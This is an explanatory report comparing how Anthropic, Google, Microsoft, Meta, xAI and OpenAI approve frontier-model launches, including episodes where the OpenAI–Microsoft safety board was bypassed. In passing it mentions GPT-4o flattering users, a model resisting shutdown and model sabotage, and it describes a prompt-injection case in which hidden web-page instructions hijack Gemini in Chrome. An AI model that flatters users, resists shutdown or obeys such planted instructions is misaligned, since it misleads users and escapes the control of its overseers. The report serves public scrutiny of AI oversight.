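On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. Its tests could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 could give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tests of earlier models had clearly ruled this out. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but since October 2024 its policy had required it to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It therefore treated the uncertainty as a reason to apply the safeguards, and called the decision to do so precautionary and provisional.

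The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse include real-time classifiers, slower monitoring that looks for attacks the classifiers missed, and procedures for quickly fixing a jailbreak. Other ASL-3 measures protect the weights from theft. Anthropic had these ready by launch day, so the Opus 4 launch showed that the policy could make the company add costly safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous. The launch didn't test whether Anthropic would hold back a finished model whose safeguards were late.

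Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch. Version 2.2, from May 14, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model's weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people bypassing the classifiers, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it shortly before the standard would apply for the first time.

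The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report. The 2024 policy allowed different safeguards for sufficiently trusted users if Anthropic controlled their access and monitored them, so the seriousness of the lapse depends on how closely it monitored the contractors. It also depends on whether Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer knew. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 only in May 2025, so the lapse was very probably under way when they approved the first Risk Report in February 2026.

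### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and removed the language that implied a pause. Its main reason was a collective action problem. If it stopped to build safeguards while less careful companies kept going, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

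According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. He also said that the highest grade of security, meant to resist the most capable states, isn't currently possible. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's announcement, adds that the thresholds had proved less clear than Anthropic expected.

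Anthropic had run into that last problem two weeks earlier. On February 10 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The February 24 rewrite replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold. By then Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, though it was not strictly required to.

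The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| When models can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
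| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply such safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the worst threats | Show the same for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-level thieves |
| Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Show that the models won't do this |
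| Automate AI research | Log and check all critical development work, improve security and attack its own safeguards | Show that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

Few items in the table would block a launch. A company following the recommendations would have to justify its decision before going ahead. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally, and its own plan for the most dangerous level is a list of work to do and publish.

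### Criticism and defence

Critics objected most to the loss of the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused an outcry, while admitting high risk in a report and defending the launch anyway will attract less attention. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and ignore the new reporting.

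They still came to see the update more favourably than they had at first. The escape clause had always made the pause conditional, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have used it. They think a company that won't keep a promise should openly drop it and explain why. Risk Reports also give the public more information than before about models used only inside the company.

This defence is stronger for the reports than for the pause. Even if the promise to pause had an escape clause, Anthropic would have had to invoke it to continue, which would have been embarrassing and might have alerted governments. Williams and Freund suggest an easy partial replacement that Version 3.4 does not include, a rule requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

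Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still pause when it chooses, and the company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview without being required to. At the end of November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) also covered a delay to training. Anthropic was therefore willing to stop without a rule requiring it, but Amodei can end a pause at his discretion as well as start one, and outsiders have no published threshold for judging when he should.

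In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced these steps, Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the speed of research. The framework may eventually set firmer rules, but for now it is a goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap, and the company doesn't treat roadmap goals as hard commitments.

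### Commitments about competitors

Anthropic retains two conditional promises to delay. If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

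These promises work in the opposite way to OpenAI's clause on rivals, because Anthropic becomes stricter when its competitors are careful or far behind. Neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the temptation to rush is greatest. Under a third commitment, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a launch.

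A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It could do so by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that two years of progress fit into one. In Anthropic's example, if effective scale normally grows 9 times in a year, it would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July Anthropic specified that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI systems to do its research before the promises to delay applied.

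### How independent the officer is

A Risk Report needs approval from both Amodei and the officer, so the officer appears to have a veto. That is more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, because OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the group. But the officer is a member of Anthropic's staff, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can remove them. If Amodei can replace the officer, the veto is less likely to hold on decisions he cares strongly about.

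The first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan from October 2024, were both Anthropic co-founders. A founder understands the models and is harder to dismiss or ignore than an ordinary compliance officer. But a founder also has a large personal stake in the company's success and has worked with Amodei for years, so an outsider would probably be more suspicious of a launch.

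The officer's duties also overlap, because the same person can propose changes to the policy, interpret it, approve decisions under it and receive complaints that someone broke it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting employees complain to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. Complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member, among others, and the board gets quarterly updates on all of them. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

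Amodei and the officer judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds. The board approves changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and revised the threshold for automated research in two of the four that followed the rewrite.

### The trust and the board

Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which helps make the trust independent of the company. Anthropic described this process when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. Trustees of this standing don't need Anthropic's approval for their careers, but they may struggle to judge technical evidence.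 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trust can't halt an ordinary release. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trust did not request a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, even though The Next Web reported that Anthropic had downgraded its own safety verdict since February.

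METR reviewed part of that report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Official reviewers under the policy have more freedom, because Anthropic promises they may publish anything except confidential information.

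Such reviews can find weaknesses. In May 2026 METR (2026) agreed with the February report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Amodei and the officer had therefore approved a conclusion that was probably right but inadequately supported, and the models were already in use by the time of METR's review.

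The trust's greatest power is over the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement in early October 2026, when the trust elected four of the seven directors and one of its four seats was vacant. Common shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected one director. If the trust's three directors opposed the other three, the chief executive would break the tie. The trust could therefore have given up its majority on a contested launch by leaving a seat empty. It would still have had a separate veto in the cases based on marginal risk.

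Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public would weaken the trust further. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's October filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. Until then, trustees who wanted to stop a launch would need some support from founders or employees.

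## Launch approval at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Meta names the two officials who can approve a frontier model. Microsoft leaves the decision to a group of unnamed executives, and Google leaves it to a forum whose members it doesn't list. xAI's 2025 framework doesn't identify a decision-maker.

### Google

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and other parts of Google put them into products such as Search and Chrome. Models and products go through separate reviews. Google wrote in its *Progress Report* (February 2026) that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Products go through Google's launch systems, central risk reviews by experts, and several review forums of their own.

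A product can create dangers that the model alone doesn't have. For example, when Gemini carries out tasks in the Chrome browser, a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it. In response, Google added a second model that blocks actions the user didn't ask for, and required the user to confirm purchases and social media posts. These safeguards are part of the browser, so people reviewing only the model could hardly judge them. Someone still has to notice when a product changes a risk that the model's reviewers had accepted, but Google didn't explain whose job that is when it described the forums.

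Google also didn't say who chairs the Launch Review forum or what happens if its members disagree. It gave more detail about its AGI Futures Council, which consists of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council makes recommendations about the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence but doesn't approve launches.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) doesn't mention the Launch Review forum. Under the framework, a model that has reached a capability threshold can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. That function is probably the forum, but Google hasn't said so explicitly.

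The earlier version 2.0 was more specific. In it, Google DeepMind (2025) gave three examples of bodies that could approve the response to a model nearing a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a longstanding review group, is co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

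Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has a new section on governance, but it is three sentences long and names nobody. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the section as "thin" but the framework as improved overall. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found it unclear which body at Google had authority. The institute urged the company to appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits.

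### What can block a Gemini model

Google is clearer about the conditions for a launch, which it bases on two kinds of threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could cause severe harm without safeguards, while one at a Tracked Capability Level could cause significant but less than severe harm. Testers assess every new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. If the model has reached neither level, Google treats the risk as acceptable.

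If the model has reached a threshold, staff build safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a Critical Capability Level, they also write a safety case. The governance function must then approve the model before it can launch, and a finding that the remaining risk is unacceptable blocks the launch.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical ones, to warn staff that a model is getting close. When a model sets off an alert, Google examines it more closely and may raise the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the threshold was too low, but it also lets Google relax a threshold after a model has reached it.

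The framework leaves room for judgement in several other places:

- Google can use marginal risk to justify a launch, by counting a rival's weaker safeguards in its own favour. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's duty to announce this publicly or Anthropic's rule on board and trust approval.
- For each critical level Google recommends a standard of security for the model's weights. It can accept a lower one if that matches what other developers do for similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.
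- A later version of a model needs a new assessment only if it is more capable in a way that Google believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
- Google may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

Google requires approval for internal use only in some cases. If a model could help outsiders build weapons or attack computers, Google relies on background checks and access restrictions to stop its own staff from misusing it. But if the danger is misalignment or automated AI research, Google must accept the risk before "high-risk" internal uses, just as it must before a public release. Its examples of such uses are building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research.

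When it launched Gemini 3, Google published a report on how the model compared with the thresholds and why the company considered it safe to deploy. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research.

### The dispute over Bard

Press reports from 2023 give a rare view of a disagreement among Google's reviewers, although the company's structure has changed since. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google, worried about competition from ChatGPT, planned a "green lane" to speed up reviews of AI products. Google was then preparing to launch its own chatbot, Bard.

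In April the newspaper reported that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch of Bard because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the director of their group then changed the risk assessment, removing the recommendation against launch and playing down the risks.

The director replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to advise whether to launch it. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to the document. She also told Bloomberg that she hadn't made the decision alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

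The two sides disagree about whether the director made the risks look smaller, and outsiders couldn't settle that without both versions of the document. Both agree that the reviewers couldn't block the launch, that their manager could edit what they had written before it went further, and that a group that included the leaders of the business made the final decision. If the director was right that the reviewers had no say on whether to launch an experiment, labelling Bard an experiment had already removed their power to advise against launching it.

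### Microsoft

Microsoft builds its own frontier models and sells other companies' models, including OpenAI's. It set up the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a separate process for Microsoft's own models.

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this at several points during training, again before deployment, and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers examine it more deeply, using extra training and tools to bring out its full ability. They then rate its danger in each area as low, medium, high or critical.

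Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium risk with ordinary safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring its risk down to medium or lower. Microsoft has promised that if it can't reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026, the same month Microsoft published this version of its framework.

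After testing, staff write a recommendation. They must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits the model adds outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers will be able to use it securely. The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", make the final decision. They must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. This helps because executives who read only the conclusions could easily miss that the testing was half-hearted.

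The officers decide whether to approve a recommendation for deployment, so staff could presumably delay a launch by refusing to write one. But Microsoft doesn't specify who writes the recommendation, so executives might be able to ask someone else. It also doesn't name the officers or set a minimum rank for their delegates.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes several people and groups who might be involved in approving a launch. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council of senior managers from across the business. The council holds oversight meetings quarterly, which is too infrequent for it to approve every launch. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to the frontier framework, but the framework doesn't require her approval for a model. A board committee hears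 regularly from the people who run the programme. None of these people or groups has explicit power to reverse a release decision.

Microsoft's framework also leaves gaps in what can block a launch. In February the company added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, but it was still deciding how much risk to accept in either area. The framework therefore has no published rating for a model that resists being shut down, though it has four for a model that helps with cyberattacks. Its fine-tuning rule covers another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Microsoft may therefore sell another company's model unchanged after only its broader AI reviews.

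Those broader reviews cover far more launches. Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review, or about seven a day. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and an automated system directs them to the relevant requirements. In the same period, more than 450 cases received a Sensitive Use review, which covers AI that could seriously injure someone, restrict human rights, or affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life. These totals don't show how often a review stopped a launch.

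Microsoft's examples suggest that reviewers more often change a product than reject it. Staff testing the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that it could draw children when the user hadn't mentioned any, for instance when asked for people jumping on a trampoline. They made the filters stricter and accepted that these would block some harmless pictures. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Use review because it can act on the user's behalf. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

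Microsoft also released MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, in stages, first to selected customers and then in a public preview in August 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which describes the earlier private preview, doesn't identify who approved the model or give its risk rating. It refers readers to a technical paper for the safety tests. Microsoft is the model's provider, but under several headings, including the acceptable use policy, the card contains only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information".

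### Meta

Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it had replaced its earlier safety framework on April 8, 2026. The new rules give most of the authority to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They first rate the model's risk without safeguards as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". After staff add safeguards, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from specialists in other fields if needed.

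Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains two different rules for the final decision. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve the model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards, so the director could approve a launch alone. In another, the director handles deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer", which gives the Chief AI Officer a veto. Neither passage requires both to agree, so a director who thought a model was unsafe could probably not stop the Chief AI Officer from releasing it.

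The director also works under the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who leads the laboratory that builds Meta's models. Wang is therefore responsible both for producing a model and for deciding whether it is safe enough to release. But Meta requires him to give the director enough staff, money and computing power to do state-of-the-art safety work.

Meta is setting up a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. All reports will go to the company's internal governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the director. An employee who believed that the Chief AI Officer and the director had approved a model improperly would therefore have to report it to them.

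Under Meta's framework, a model is high-risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the listed catastrophes, such as a cheap cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties. Meta can release it only after showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. A critical rating can stop development as well as release. A model is critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to such a catastrophe. It is also critical if releasing it would make a catastrophe possible in a way nothing else does, and Meta can't reduce that risk under the planned form of release. In the second case, Meta would have to change the plan, for example by keeping the weights private, or wait for better safeguards.

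Meta applies a lighter check before A/B tests. If a new version is likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones, staff make a preliminary assessment before any users get it, and they must add safeguards first if the risk is materially higher.

Every launch at Meta, whether or not it involves AI, must also go through a company-wide risk review, separate from the privacy reviews that the Federal Trade Commission ordered. The board oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't give it a specific power to halt or reverse a model's release.

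### A recent decision at Meta

Meta publishes a preparedness report with each major release. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind the launch of Muse Spark, and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version that reasons for longer and uses several agents at once. Meta rated the newer version high-risk because, without safeguards, it might have given dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons. Meta decided that the safeguards it had built for Muse Spark were still good enough.

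Some of the results were slightly worse than Muse Spark's. The new version refused 95.4% of one set of dangerous biology requests, down from 98.0%, so the share it failed to refuse more than doubled. It also scored higher on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, 60.9% against 55.7%. But it still refused as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and far more often than the OpenAI and Google models in the same comparison, and Meta has other protections, including monitoring for users who keep trying. The decision therefore looks defensible, although a reviewer could reasonably have asked why a more capable model should refuse less often.

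The approval also depended on how Meta planned to release the model. Users could reach it only through a chat window and couldn't connect their own tools, so Meta didn't repeat its most demanding cybersecurity tests. It also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons until a later release made one necessary. These reasons would no longer apply if Meta sold access to developers, who could connect the model to their own software.

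The report describes oversight by "key decision-makers such as" the Chief AI Officer and the director, working with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. It doesn't specify which of the two approved the model, or whether anyone objected. So the contradiction in the framework remains unresolved, even for a launch that Meta reported on in detail.

### xAI

METR included xAI's Risk Management Framework in its comparison of twelve companies' policies. The framework's August 2025 version set numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in xAI's tests, such as those about biological and chemical weapons, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure.

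xAI's framework provided for people to own particular risks, but it didn't name the official or committee that approves a release. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, often announces release dates for its Grok models himself. This suggests that he has the final say, though it reveals nothing about what evidence he sees or who advises him. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later, so the public had no safety report to read at launch.

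### The six companies compared

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group a veto. The same criticism applies to Meta, where the reviewers below the two named officials can only advise. The table below shows who holds each role under the companies' published rules. "Not named" means the rules don't identify anyone, though the company may well have someone in the role.

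| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse or halt the decision | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated deputy | Board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | System card and reasons for major deployments |
| Anthropic | Specialist staff, with written internal criticism of Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named for ordinary launches; board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | System card, and a Risk Report every three to six months |
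| Google | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Not named | Model card and a report on capability thresholds |
| Microsoft | Staff, not named | Executive Officers for AI governance or their delegates | Not named; board has general oversight | Model's abilities, limits, test results and risk rating |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other specialists | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk; another passage requires the former | Not named; board oversees compliance | Preparedness report |
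| xAI | Not named | Not named | Not named | Model card |

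## Launches that went around the Deployment Safety Board

Before OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, it reviewed its most capable models jointly with Microsoft, through the Deployment Safety Board. Journalists and witnesses have described three episodes in 2022 and 2023 in which someone skipped the board, misreported its decisions or tried to avoid it. Many of the details became widely known in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman, and in May, when former OpenAI executives and directors testified in Musk's lawsuit.

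### What the board reviewed

OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft built them into its own products, including the search engine Bing, so either company could release the same model to the public. Microsoft (2023) described the board to the UK government before that year's AI Safety Summit. It said the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, when no law required such a review.

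A model needed the board's review only if it reached a capability threshold that the two companies had agreed on. The review had to happen before the model's first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning its use in another product. Staff wrote detailed papers for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The papers covered attacks by testers and, where appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft alone then reviewed the model a second time, inside the finished product, where it could add filters and other safeguards.

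Microsoft said several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint review. When it described the board, it didn't name the members, say how many each company chose, or explain what happened when they disagreed. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's representatives could veto a Microsoft launch or only argue against it.

The reviews seem to have been fairly rough at first. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said at the trial that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time (thevergetoday, *Making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry," Toner says*, 2026).

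### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who didn't know they were using it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises The New Yorker's findings on the test. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. The New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and by Dario Amodei. Amodei had left OpenAI in 2020, so he could not have given a first-hand account of the test.

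There is also public evidence of the test. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that the company had been testing a chatbot called "Sidney" the previous November. Early users had already run into problems like those that later made Bing Chat notorious, when it behaved so strangely in long conversations that Microsoft limited each one to five turns. This evidence supports the claim that a test took place, but it is weaker evidence about which model Microsoft used. Published accounts differ on the model. The New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16* refers to "an early version of ChatGPT", while thezvi's own commentary calls it an early version of GPT-4.

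Microsoft could run the test because it had its own access to OpenAI's technology. It had a licence to use the models in Bing, Office, Windows and its cloud service, and a few of its teams had access to the code and weights, according to Siasat's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relayed another outlet's report based on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI could keep a model out of its own products, but if Microsoft's engineers already had a working copy, OpenAI could only object or try to enforce its contract. A joint board has little power over such a partner unless the partner's own managers refuse to launch without the board's approval.

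According to The New Yorker, Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning the test. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, was leaving a meeting when an employee asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored". OpenAI was not responsible for Microsoft's decision to skip the review, but Altman could have told the directors as soon as he knew. They might then have asked Microsoft to stop the test, or at least insisted on firmer terms for the next model.

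Microsoft said in 2023 that the board reviewed GPT-4. This is compatible with the reports, because the board could have reviewed the model after the India test and before OpenAI released it to everyone. Putting a model into a public search engine looks very much like downstream deployment under the rule Microsoft described, so Microsoft would have a weak case for arguing that a limited trial wasn't yet a deployment. Its description of the board doesn't mention the India test or address whether small trials needed approval.

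Rosie Campbell, who testified for Musk's side, thought the India test itself posed little risk but set a bad precedent. That seems right. The early Bing chatbot could upset people, but nobody has suggested that it could help them build a weapon. A partner that can skip the review for a fairly harmless model can also skip it for a dangerous one, and by then it will be used to doing so.

thezvi thinks the test did have one lasting effect, because it put the idea of "Sydney", the chatbot's better-known spelling, into the data used to train later models. Models learn from text on the web, which includes what people write about earlier chatbots, and a company can't withdraw that text as it can withdraw a product. The much more public launch in February 2023 would probably have had the same effect anyway.

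### Altman's assurance to the directors

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The summary also says Altman failed to tell the directors about the India test. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi called Hagey's newspaper account of Altman's firing by far the best researched.

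Altman's assurance bypassed the directors' oversight, but not necessarily the joint board's review. The account doesn't establish that OpenAI released the other two features without approval, since the joint board may have approved them later or OpenAI may have held them back. But a director who believes the reviewers have approved a controversial feature has no reason to ask what worried them or to consider delaying the launch.

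The directors could hardly have noticed the error from Altman's briefing alone. The joint board reported to the two companies' managements, and the directors heard about its decisions from Altman, whose launches it was reviewing. Toner discovered the error with one request for the records. OpenAI could have prevented it by having the reviewers send their decisions, including any conditions, directly to the directors.

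It is harder to know why Altman said this. He may have lied, confused features the board had approved with others still under review, or repeated a mistake by one of his staff. Toner could establish from the documents that the assurance was wrong, but not what Altman believed when he gave it. "Approved" and "on track for approval" are also easy to mix up in a long meeting, and the public has no minutes to check his exact words.

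Altman said under oath, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and described the episodes that led to his firing as misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That answer is about his dealings with the directors in general and doesn't explain why he named three approvals when there was one.

The New Yorker presented the episode as part of a wider pattern. Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages for the directors before they fired Altman, and Amodei had kept notes on his own disputes with Altman. According to the magazine, neither collection contained a single conclusive piece of evidence, but they described many alleged deceptions, including some about safety requirements, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own. thezvi thought the article was mostly fair, though written to make Altman look suspicious.

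A pattern is a reason to doubt the innocent explanation of any one case. But the people who collected the examples already distrusted Altman, and they had less reason to record the times his assurances were correct. Hagey's and The New Yorker's accounts may also share some sources.

### GPT-4 Turbo

Of the three episodes, only the third has a widely reported sworn account of the central conversation from a senior executive. On May 6, 2026, the court played a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to techyes (2026), which carries a report from The Verge.

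The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. After speaking to Altman, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. According to AI Directory, Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and Murati made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board anyway. If so, the attempt to go around the safety board failed.

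Musk's lawyers gave a different account. Their expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, assumed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. That standard is reasonable, but Schizer did not witness the events. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour for an opinion based on assumed facts, and Murati's testimony contradicts one of them. The judge had also told the jurors that what lawyers say in their questions is not evidence.

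It may have been unclear whether the rule applied to GPT-4 Turbo. The joint board had already reviewed GPT-4, and its thresholds were based on what a model could do. If GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper to run but no more capable, someone at OpenAI could have argued in good faith that the earlier review covered it. The argument for a new review is that retraining can change a model's behavior even when its abilities barely change, as OpenAI found when a later update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

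Altman's reported statement would have prevented that argument. He told Murati the lawyers had decided the review was unnecessary, and most executives would defer to lawyers on what a company's rules require. If he had presented this as his own opinion, she could have disputed it as head of technology. The statement worked less well on Murati because she could ask Kwon directly. An engineer three levels down might not have felt able to question a message from the chief executive, or have known whom to ask.

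OpenAI could close this gap by accepting only written exemptions from the person with authority to grant them. Its current framework at least leaves unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group.

Murati can say what Altman told her because she took part in the conversation. The public knows what Kwon said through her account, and he may remember it differently. She was asked about her understanding, so her answer establishes that she thought Altman's statement was false, but not that he knew it was. He could have asked a lawyer a vague question and come away with the answer he was hoping for.

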